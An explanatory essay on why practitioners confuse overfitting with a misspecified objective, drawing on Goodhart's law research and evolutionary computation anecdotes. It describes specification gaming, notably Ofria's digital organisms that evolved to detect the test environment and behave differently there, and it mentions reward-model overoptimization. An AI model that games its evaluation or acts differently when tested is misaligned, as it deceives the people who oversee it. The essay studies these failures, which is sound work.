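# Why practitioners confuse overfitting with a misspecified objective, and what it costs

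## What overfitting and objective misspecification mean

In machine learning, engineers collect examples, choose a score, and let an algorithm adjust a model until it scores well, instead of writing the rules themselves. Sometimes the finished system scores well but doesn't do what its makers wanted. A neutral name for this is an *unintended solution*. Practitioners tend to attribute it either to overfitting, where the model has learned accidental patterns in its examples, or to objective misspecification, where the score never measured the right thing.

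In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a failure that can be explained as either overfitting or a misspecified objective. Engineers ask a model to speed up some code. The rewrite passes every test they supplied and does very well on the speed benchmark, but it has a subtle bug on an input that no test covers. One engineer might call this overfitting, because the rewrite works on the tested inputs but fails to generalize to others. A colleague might blame the objective, because the model was asked only to pass the tests and make the code fast, and it did both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for both readings and add that neither requires deliberate deception. The choice matters because the engineer who suspects overfitting will collect more tests of the same kind, while the colleague will want to change what the tests check.

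### The basic terms

During *training*, the algorithm adjusts the model using a set of examples called the training sample. The team keeps other examples, called *held-out data*, out of training and uses them to estimate the model's performance on new cases.

The *intended objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down or can measure it. An algorithm needs a number to work on, so the designers supply a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a label, a reward or a suite of tests. Google's *Datasets*, part of the company's machine learning course, advises engineers to prefer labels that record the target directly and, since these are often unavailable, to check how well any proxy approximates the target. In a few fields, the proxy and the objective coincide. For example, if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker tests for exactly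 what the designers want.

*Overfitting*, in the narrow sense, is good performance on the training sample that does not carry over to new data scored by the same measure. IEEE's *Overfitting* adds that the new data come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Some writers use the word more broadly, for any case in which measured performance overstates real performance. A textbook chapter, also titled *Overfitting*, gives the example of a website that ranks restaurants by average star rating. Restaurants with a single five-star review take the top places, because one lucky review is common but a long unbroken run of them almost never happens. Luck affects a restaurant's average less as it gets more reviews.

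Now suppose that most of the reviews come from the owners' friends. A thousand reviews would then be little more useful than ten. In *objective misspecification*, the proxy measures something other than the intended objective, so the gap remains even with unlimited fresh data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a more serious example, in which a team trains a self-driving system to imitate human drivers and compares two models. Model A predicts human steering slightly better than Model B on wide, empty roads but responds worse to rare hazards. Because the hazards are rare, A gets the better average score, though it is far more dangerous. Collecting more driving data in the same proportions would not reverse the ranking.

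Statisticians also use "misspecified" to describe a fault in the model, which can occur even when the score is good. This is called model mismatch or specification error, and it means that the chosen family of models contains nothing that can represent the true relationship (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). The usual example is fitting a straight line to curved data.

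*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. A cow detector whose training and test photographs all show grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the more familiar wording to Keith Hoskin and credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The law describes what happens when people optimise a proxy, but a proxy can be wrong before anyone optimises it.

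### An identity that separates the faults

Let an error rate be the share of cases that a model gets wrong. Its *intended error* is the share it gets wrong by the standard of the intended objective. Then:

intended error = training error on the proxy
+ (proxy error on fresh data − training error on the proxy)
+ (intended error − proxy error on fresh data)

The terms on the right cancel to leave the intended error, so the identity holds for any model without assumptions. It is useful because different fixes change different brackets. The first bracket is the *sampling gap*, and a large one is overfitting in the narrow sense. The last bracket is the *proxy gap*, where objective misspecification shows up.

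The textbook chapter *Generalization* describes proxy error on fresh data as the error a team would see on an endless stream of new examples from the same distribution. Nobody has such a stream, so teams use a finite held-out set. Bandeira and colleagues therefore object to the common habit of defining the sampling gap as test error minus training error. That difference only estimates the gap, and treating it as the gap itself can hide noise in the test set, the effects of reusing it, and distribution shift.

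Deployment under new conditions adds a fourth term, the *shift gap*, which is intended error in the new conditions minus intended error in the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of identity in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the drop into parts due to years of tuning against the old test set, a changed distribution, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way. Heavy tuning should have hurt the newest models most, but the newer, more accurate models tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from slightly harder pictures. A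 shift gap of around ten points can evidently arise even when researchers work carefully to avoid one.

The terms in such a sum can be negative, as *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) notes of its own additive split of error, so a small total may hide two large faults that offset each other. The boundaries between terms are also partly a matter of convention. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of data as part of the proxy, so by their definition the cow detector has a bad proxy, whereas the identity above would give it a shift gap. Measuring a shift gap does not reveal its causes, which may include goal misgeneralisation, where a system trained on a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions.

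### An invented help desk

Suppose a company wants a model to predict whether a drafted reply will solve a customer's problem. It has no record of which problems its past replies solved, but it does know when each support ticket closed. It therefore trains the model on "ticket closed within a day" as a proxy for "problem solved".

The model is wrong on 4% of the training tickets and on 7% of fresh tickets with the same closure label. The team then asks customers whether their problems went away, and by their answers the model is wrong on 22%. The identity gives 22 = 4 + 3 + 15, where 3 points are the sampling gap and 15 are the proxy gap.

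If the team had stopped at the held-out tickets, it would have seen a 7% error rate and been fairly content. That figure is a good estimate of the error it measures. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) explains why a team needs held-out data. The usual statistical guarantee that an average settles near its true value applies to a fixed model's error on examples that played no part in choosing it. It doesn't apply to the training error, because training picks the model to suit the training sample. For errors between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over *m* held-out examples misses the true value by more than ε is below 2·exp(−2ε²*m*). With 20,000 held-out tickets, the 7% is within about one point of the truth with 95% confidence.

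That guarantee holds only if the held-out tickets come from the distribution of interest, as the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* points out, and if nobody has used them to pick the model. A team that keeps choosing whichever version does best on one held-out set will eventually overfit that set too.

Meeting both conditions does not help with the 15-point gap, because the calculation compares the model's predictions on held-out tickets with the closure labels, not with the customers' opinions. Suppose two companies have identical ticket records. At one, every quickly closed ticket is a solved problem and every slow one is unsolved. At the other, many customers closed their tickets because they gave up. The companies' held-out sets are identical, so any statistic computed from them is the same for both, however many tickets they contain. Distinguishing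 the companies requires tickets labeled with the customers' own reports, and a few hundred would be enough to reveal a gap as large as 15 points.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the general point that a model can be close to optimal on its learning objective and still be arbitrarily far from optimal on the developers' real goal.

### More data

Suppose the team collects ten times as many tickets. If the sampling gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it falls from 3 points to 3/√10, or about 1 point.

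| Part of the error (percentage points) | Now | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Training error on the proxy | 4 | 4 |
| Sampling gap | 3 | about 1 |
| Proxy gap | 15 | 15 |
| Intended error | 22 | about 20 |

The company has paid for ten times the data and removed about a tenth of the error that its customers experience.

The square root comes from learning theory. A bound in Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, says that with probability 1 − δ the true error of every model in a family is at most its training error plus

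2·√((8*d*·log(e*n*/*d*) + 2·log(4/δ)) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how flexible the family is. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, multiplying *n* by ten divides this margin by about 3.2. The bound is a ceiling, though, and real gaps may shrink faster or slower.

The table also depends on other assumptions. The new tickets must resemble the old ones. Training error must stay at 4%, which is a little optimistic because a larger sample is usually harder to fit. The customers who answered must be representative and right about their own problems. If mostly annoyed customers replied, part of the 15 points comes from who replied. The retrained model must also disagree with customers about as often as the old one did, beyond its errors on closure.

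A model can also fail to improve with more data because it is too simple for the pattern it is fitting, so a lack of improvement doesn't prove that the proxy is bad. Gardos (2026), in lecture slides for a data science course at Boston University, contrasts a very flexible curve fitted to ten points with a straight line fitted to a cubic. For the flexible curve, the gap between training and validation error narrows as data are added. For the straight line, the two errors quickly meet at a high level, and more data don't reduce them. This model mismatch would appear in the identity as a high training error. The help desk's training error is 4%, so mismatch is an unlikely explanation there.

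A problem similar to the help-desk one occurs in medicine. In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Eran Tal describes what he calls target specification bias, which occurs when the designers of a decision tool define its target as something other than what physicians want predicted. Tal argues that improving the data or the model alone cannot resolve it.

### More optimisation

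The proxy gap can grow beyond 15 points as the team gets better at predicting closure, even while the product slowly improves. Each prediction is a yes or a no, so whenever the two labels disagree, the model is wrong by exactly one of them. The labels must therefore disagree on at least 15% of tickets (22 − 7) and at most 29% (22 + 7). If they disagree on 20%, a model that predicted closure perfectly would be wrong on exactly those tickets, judged by the customers' reports. Its proxy gap would be 20 points, up from 15, although its intended error would have fallen from 22% to 20%.

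The problem can get worse once the company uses the model to choose replies. A ticket closes quickly if the reply fixes the fault or if it makes the customer give up, and software that selects for quick closure will find both kinds of reply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect in systems that learn from human preferences, in which selection pushes the output towards regions where the proxy is high but true acceptability may not be.

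How much harm optimising a proxy does depends on how the discrepancy between proxy and goal is distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy score as the goal plus a discrepancy, and represent harder optimisation as a higher minimum proxy score. In their mildest case, both parts follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If the two are also independent and the goal has three times the variance, about three quarters of each gain in the proxy is improvement in the goal and the rest is discrepancy. The gap between proxy and goal then widens without limit while the goal keeps improving, an outcome they call benign.

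They also work through a case in which extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, raising the threshold drives the expected value of the goal down to its minimum. For the help desk, the result depends on whether the replies that close tickets fastest are mostly very good answers or mostly ways of getting rid of people, and closure times alone are not enough to tell which.

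## The view that unintended solutions are a form of overfitting

Some researchers see little need to separate the sampling gap from the proxy gap. If a system scores well and works badly, they call it overfitting, whatever the cause. They have a decent case, since readers of a published score mainly want to know whether it is inflated and care less about why. Training too hard on a small sample can also produce the same pattern as training too hard on the wrong measure. In both cases, real performance can improve, level off and then get worse while the score keeps rising.

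### Langford's eleven methods

The machine learning researcher John Langford gave an early, explicit version of the broad definition in a 2005 blog post, *Clever Methods of Overfitting*. He proposed widening "overfitting" from its traditional, narrow sense to "over-representing the performance of systems" in general. His table lists eleven ways researchers do this, with remedies. He had seen all of them in practice and admitted to using a couple himself.

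Most of the eleven kinds of overfitting are sampling faults. In "traditional overfitting", a researcher trains a complex predictor on too few examples. The remedies are to hold out untouched test examples, use a simpler predictor, get more data or average over many predictors. In "parameter tweak overfitting", the researcher picks the settings that do best on the test set. In "old datasets", a whole field makes the same mistake by tuning its algorithms to one benchmark for years. "Overfitting by review" happens when ten groups submit papers and a conference accepts the one with the best result, which was probably also lucky.

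Two entries, "choice of measure" and "reprobleming", differ from the others. The first means reporting whichever measure, such as accuracy, error rate or F1, makes a method look best. The second means altering the problem until performance improves, for example by ignoring that false positives and false negatives are not equally harmful.

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, ten of whom are ill. Model A calls everyone healthy and makes 10 mistakes. Model B finds nine of the ten but raises 40 false alarms, so it makes 41 mistakes. A is more accurate, at 99.0% to B's 95.9%. But if missing an illness is fifty times as harmful as a false alarm, A's mistakes do 500 units of harm and B's do 90. Both comparisons would stay the same with a million patients from the same population, so the fault is in the objective. Langford's remedies fit that diagnosis. For "choice of measure", he recommends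 standard measures, such as the one "directly motivated by the problem". For "reprobleming", he recommends clear problem specifications and tells readers to discount papers that reproblem.

His entry on "brittle" measures falls in between, because the problem comes from sampling but the remedy is to change the measure. He explains in the comments that the usual held-out guarantee works for a plain error rate but not for a loss with no upper limit, since a very rare example can have a large enough loss to dominate the average.

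Langford's broad use of "overfitting" suits his purpose of warning people who write and review papers, because a reviewer can reject an inflated result without working out how to repair the system behind it. Still, most of the long discussion under the post is about a sampling question, how far to trust cross-validation, which reuses one dataset for both training and testing.

### Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the shared curve

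In 2022, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that overfitting is the machine learning version of a very general phenomenon. He named it the strong version of Goodhart's law: when people optimise a measure effectively enough, the thing it was meant to measure gets worse.

Sohl-Dickstein starts with his own work on image classifiers. The goal is accuracy on a set of test images. He can't train on those, so he trains on other images. He can't train on accuracy directly either, because it changes in jumps and the training algorithm needs a smooth quantity, so he uses a substitute called cross-entropy. At first, cross-entropy on the training images and accuracy on the test images improve together. Once training has exhausted what the two have in common, test accuracy stops improving, and with more training it often gets worse, sometimes drastically. Sohl-Dickstein sees the same pattern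 in schools that drill pupils for standardised tests and in science when researchers get a cash bonus for each publication.

The classifier is a good example for his view. Its proxy differs from the goal in both the sample and the measure, and the curve alone doesn't show which difference caused the problem.

The view also has mathematical support. Maier and colleagues point out that a finite sample changes the objective itself, because the algorithm minimises average error on the examples it has rather than over all cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same goal-plus-discrepancy model as Majka and El-Mhamdi. If the goal is accuracy on all future data and the proxy is accuracy on the training sample, overfitting becomes a special case of Goodhart's law, which is a weaker claim than saying that the two are identical. Maier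 and colleagues also treat misspecification as a separate error.

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein says that overfitting refers to the proxy becoming better than the goal, and that the goal need not get worse in absolute terms. The worsening therefore needs its own explanation, which he gives through a small experiment that fits three models to the same ten points. A model with 4 parameters cannot reach every point and draws a smooth approximation. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through all ten and stays smooth in between. A model with 10 parameters can only just hit every point, and it swings wildly everywhere else. On this account, the damage is greatest when a model's capacity roughly matches the complexity of the proxy task. This is plausible for curve fitting, but it is harder to see what it would mean for a school.

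He then takes six remedies from machine learning and suggests, not always seriously, how society might use them.

| Remedy | In machine learning | Elsewhere | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better proxy | Collect training examples that resemble the conditions of use | Rewrite laws and incentives | The proxy |
| Regularisation | Penalise large parameters | Charge a small fee for every email | How hard the system optimises |
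| Noise | Randomly disturb inputs and parameters | Hold school tests on unannounced dates | How hard the system optimises |
| Early stopping | Stop when a separate validation score gets worse | Suspend trading when prices swing too much | How hard the system optimises |
| Less capacity | Use a smaller model | Limit campaign finance | How hard the system optimises |
| More capacity | Use a much larger model | Invest in basic research on clean energy | Neither; the hope is that proxy and goal stop competing |

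Only the first row changes what the system aims at. Even there, the machine learning version usually means gathering more suitable examples and scoring them the same way as before.

### Is Goodhart's law broader?

The question also came up on LessWrong, a forum with many posts on AI safety, in the comments on *Tests make creating AI hard*. One commenter wrote that "Overfitting is the same thing as goodhart's law." Another replied that Goodhart's law is broader, because its standard examples include adversaries trying to break the proxy, and overfitting involves no such adversaries.

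Another comment in the thread helps explain the disagreement. It describes over-optimising a proxy as "also known as overfitting" and says that developers notice it by trying the model on a test set and checking the thing they actually care about. A test set scored that way would catch both faults, so there would be little practical need to distinguish the two terms. But the help desk's held-out tickets had closure labels, so they could only reveal the sampling gap.

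*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. Some of these mechanisms resemble overfitting much more closely than others.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the variant of Goodhart's law closest to overfitting. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scorers partly selects for noise, as when a team chooses the best of fifty models on a small test set. But the noise need not come from a small sample. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will be somewhat disappointing, and measuring a million more people would not help, because height is only part of what makes a good player. This variant also has the weakest claim to the name. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the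 original law doesn't seem to be about it, and that any natural definition that included it would be very broad.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes a system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation (predicting between known points) and extrapolation (predicting beyond them). One cause is too few observations to uncover the true relationship, which sounds like overfitting, but Manheim and Garrabrant's machine learning example is *underfitting*. An engineer assumes a simple curve because the more complicated terms are tiny in the observed range, then optimises into a range where those terms matter. A simpler model, one of the standard cures for overfitting, would make this worse. Another cause is a real change of regime,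 as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Held-out readings from ordinary days would not reveal this error.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the system changes the relationship. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests are correlated. If a teacher trains everyone in general test-taking skills, one of the traits that linked the scores changes, and each test then predicts the other less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but selecting for length produces long answers that are no better. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant introduced the four types, the causal type goes away if people merely look for cases where the proxy is already high instead of intervening to raise it,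 whereas overfitting does not.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the money. The authorities could not have predicted the breeding from a larger sample of dead cobras collected before the reward.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* groups the regressional and extremal variants as over-optimisation mistakes. The broad view is most convincing for roughly these cases, since optimising less should help with both.

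### Can noise alone make things worse?

Selection on noise is the part of Goodhart's law that most resembles overfitting. If noise alone could produce the strong version of the law, in which optimizing a proxy worsens results on the actual goal, that would be a good reason to treat Goodhart's law and overfitting as the same problem.

Take the simplest case. Each candidate has a true value *V* and a measurement error *X*, both drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is *V* + *X*. Suppose that a candidate scores 3. Since *V* and *X* have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, and the expected true value is 1.5. More generally, for a score *s*,

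expected true value = *s* × variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of *X*)

The score of 3 is twice the candidate's expected value, but that expected value is still far above the average of 0, and the chance that the candidate is worse than average is only about 2%. A candidate that scores 6 has an expected value of 3, so doubling the score doubles both the overestimate and the expected benefit. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa work through this kind of case in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) and conclude that such a proxy "is inefficient, but it's not doomed".

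The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Thomas and Kwa show that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. In their example, the expected true value rises with the threshold at first, then falls back towards the average of all candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, the limit is selecting about the top half of candidates, and with 0.99 it is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

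Noise alone can produce a curve that rises and then falls, which counts in favour of the broad view. But as long as the error is independent of the true value, a better candidate needs less luck to clear any given threshold, so selecting candidates above the threshold cannot lower the average true value below what it was before selection. Independent noise therefore cannot produce the outcome in Sohl-Dickstein's strong law, where the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimised at all. He similarly writes that the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best-looking of many estimates to be too high, explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows but not why the goal gets worse.

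The assumption that errors are independent of true values is also fragile. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for everyone else. This measurement is more accurate than one whose error has a standard deviation of 2 for everyone. Yet almost every candidate who scores 20 will have a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error, so the expected true value at that score is below 1. It would be 4 if the error had a standard deviation of 2 for everyone.

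A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post thought independence was implausible in the cases people worry about. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy humans, but they wouldn't in a world where lifeless imitations of people far outnumbered actual people.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a small simulation of a recommender system to show the effect a dependent error can have. The system's designers judge each version by a measure that underestimates how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the setting that scores highest on the measure, at about 61,000, delivers a true satisfaction of under 1,000, while another setting would have delivered more than 56,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard the example as only suggestive. Still, the measure's error comes from a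 wrong assumption about users rather than from sampling, and testing more settings would not have corrected it.

### Trade-offs

John Wentworth argues in *Constructing Goodhart* that optimising a noisy proxy does harm only when there is also a trade-off. He uses an old story about Soviet nail factories, which made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because the authorities judged them by the number of nails. The value of a factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of its nails. Adding machines affects only the number, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to install. It is a poor guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails but also smaller ones.

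Even then, the harm isn't automatic. If the factory has been making giant useless nails, shrinking the mould improves both number and size. The trouble starts once the factory can only improve one quality by giving up some of another, which economists call a Pareto optimum. Wentworth expects most real systems to start there, because people readily agree on improvements that involve no trade-off and make them early. From that point, increasing the number of nails always makes their size or strength worse. This may still be worthwhile for a while if the factory was making too few nails, but eventually it won't be.

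Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a more general model, introduced by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which true value depends on several features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

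In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, written *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, the budget requires 2^*x* + 2^*y* to be at most 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leaves no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. This is worse than starting with 3 of each, which totals 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, which totals 4. Whether optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing therefore depends on the starting point. Neth's condition for harm is that the proxy leaves out something so important that reducing it to the minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. This condition seems fairly weak for most things people care about. The result only concerns the long run and does not show how soon the decline begins.

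The factory counts its nails correctly, and Neth's happiness score has no measurement error. Performance on the actual goal can still fall in both cases, and more data would not help because the problem is not a difference between the sample and the population.

### Which remedies carry over

The broad view is right that all these cases can follow a similar curve, so its advice to stop optimizing early can be useful. A factory that stops trying to raise its nail count early enough will still make usable nails, whether its managers see the problem as overfitting or a misspecified objective.

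Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the most effective single tool against catastrophic overfitting. In machine learning, people usually decide when to stop by watching the validation score. But if that score uses the same faulty measure as training, as with the help desk's closure labels, it won't show them when to stop. Neth considers a version in which people only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. When it falls, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. This requires far less than a full measurement of the goal, but it does require some information about the goal, which more data about the proxy won't supply.

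Other limits on optimisation have mixed theoretical support. For example, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that penalising departures from a starting model works when errors in the reward have light tails but can fail when they have heavy ones.

Of the remedies for overfitting, more capacity is the hardest for the broad view to explain. Much larger models often overfit less harmfully, and Sohl-Dickstein says that adding capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning but is a terrible idea for institutions with misaligned goals. A nail factory with better machinery would make more tiny nails. If overfitting and a bad objective were the same phenomenon, it would be odd for one remedy to help with the first and aggravate the second. A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* similarly granted that overfitting fits Wentworth's model but said that most of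 the usual solutions to it don't generalise to problems such as those in management.

Langford's table avoids this problem by giving each method its own remedy, but the word "overfitting" alone does not identify a remedy. A hospital that knew only that its screening model had overfitted could not tell whether to collect more patient records or change how it counts mistakes.

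## The view from evolutionary computation: search exploits the evaluation

When a system scores well but works badly, researchers in evolutionary computation usually suspect the way they scored it before they suspect overfitting.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random, which may be robot bodies, circuits or pieces of code. It scores each candidate with a *fitness function*, copies high scorers more often than low ones, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. The researcher's goals affect the search only through the score and the rules of the test. Random changes are also not bound by the conventions that human designers follow without thinking, so the search is likely to find any easy way to a high score. Users notice such shortcuts early because the candidates are often bodies moving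 in a simulated world, where anyone watching can see that something is wrong.

### A collection of anecdotes

For decades, researchers mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call for them to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published a "greatest hits" selection of 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), with the contributors as co-authors. The journal *Artificial Life* published a later version in 2020.

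The collection has four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that rewarded something other than what the researcher meant, and "unintended debugging" covers results that depended on faults in software or hardware. The other two cover valid solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations and results that resemble biology.

The organisers picked these stories because they were striking, and people whose experiments went as planned had little reason to write in. The collection therefore cannot show how often unintended solutions occur or which causes are more common. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between the intended and actual selection criteria, but this is an informed opinion, and they leave a survey of practitioners to future work. Published papers don't help much either, because by convention they report the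 final successful experiment and omit failed attempts.

### Scores and examples

Peter Krcah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall towers that never moved, because a tower's centre of gravity starts high. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing.

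Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot up into the air. The foot had started as the lowest block, so this counted as a jump. More trials would have given the creature the same high score, since it really did lift its foot that far. Krcah needed a different score, and his first attempt at one had created another loophole.

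Some cases classed as misspecified fitness functions were faults in the examples. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were food every generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. But the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could score perfectly by alternating between eating and not eating. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order, without changing what they rewarded. This failure is closer to the cow detector that relies on grass than to Krcah's jumpers.

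Charles Ofria tried both kinds of repair in one experiment. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

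Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, much as an engineer would replace an unrepresentative test set. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by changing what he measured, tracking copying speed along each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

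### Creativity, bug reports and rewritten scores

Lehman and colleagues call these results creative, meaning original and effective. They also treat exploits as useful bug reports. They advise expecting several rounds of revision, looking for loopholes as an adversary would, and watching the solutions regularly.

Revising the fitness function can take longer than people are willing to wait. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

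A surprising solution can also be correct. Babak Hodjat evolved programs for a multiplexer problem, in which a program must output the right one of several input signals. Some of the programs had fewer rules than the task seemed to need, so he suspected a bug in the fitness calculation. He tested every possible case and found no errors. The programs were using the order in which the system evaluated their rules to do part of the computation. The test was conclusive because Hodjat could list every input and knew the right answer for each, which few engineers can do for their own problems.

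### Thompson's tone discriminator

Lehman and colleagues list Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit among the results that exceeded expectations, although its success depended on quirks of one chip. Thompson wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997).

He evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip of small logic cells that software can reconnect. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of 100 cells in one corner of a chip with 4,096 cells. The circuit had no clock and no external timing components. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeated every 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

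Thompson scored every candidate on the real chip. He played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. Fitness was proportional to

|*k*₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

When the two constants in the score were both 1, small effects in the measuring equipment gave some credit to useless circuits that copied the input to the output, and the search could not get past them. Before the successful run, Thompson corrected this misspecified objective by choosing constants that gave such circuits a score of zero.

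The run took 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, over two to three weeks. The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held as many constant as he could without affecting its behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One cell's function output was connected to nothing, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Gordon and Bentley report in *Evolving Hardware* that some of the mechanisms remained unexplained after months of analysis.

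When Thompson loaded the best candidate into a different region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Gordon and Bentley add that the design didn't transfer reliably to other chips. The circuit worked perfectly within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, the temperature range during evolution, but its output was no longer steady when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Lehman and colleagues slightly overstate this sensitivity when they say the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions.

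A more recent experiment had a worse result. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a target frequency, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. The circuit was somewhat unsteady even on its original chip, where the frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 Hz. The chips themselves also differed. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at anything from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz on four of them.

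### Why this resembles overfitting

Forum commenters have argued over whether Thompson's circuit overfitted. It fits the narrow definition well if each chip counts as one example, because Thompson tested his candidates on many bursts of sound but only one chip. The circuit generalised well to other tones, giving a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, but it didn't generalise to other chips, even when scored by the same formula. The formula was reasonable, since a circuit that scored well on every chip would have been what Thompson wanted.

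The temperature problem is slightly different because running the circuit at 43 °C takes it outside the conditions in which it evolved, so the loss is a shift gap. The obvious remedy for both problems is still to keep the score and vary the conditions.

Testing each candidate on more chips should help. Suppose a circuit works only on chips with a certain quirk, and 30% of chips have it. The chance that five randomly chosen chips all have the quirk is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, so a candidate that depends on it will almost always fail on at least one of them, and selection will favour candidates that don't. But if 95% of chips have the quirk, all five will have it about 77% of the time, and the search may well produce a circuit that fails on one chip in twenty.

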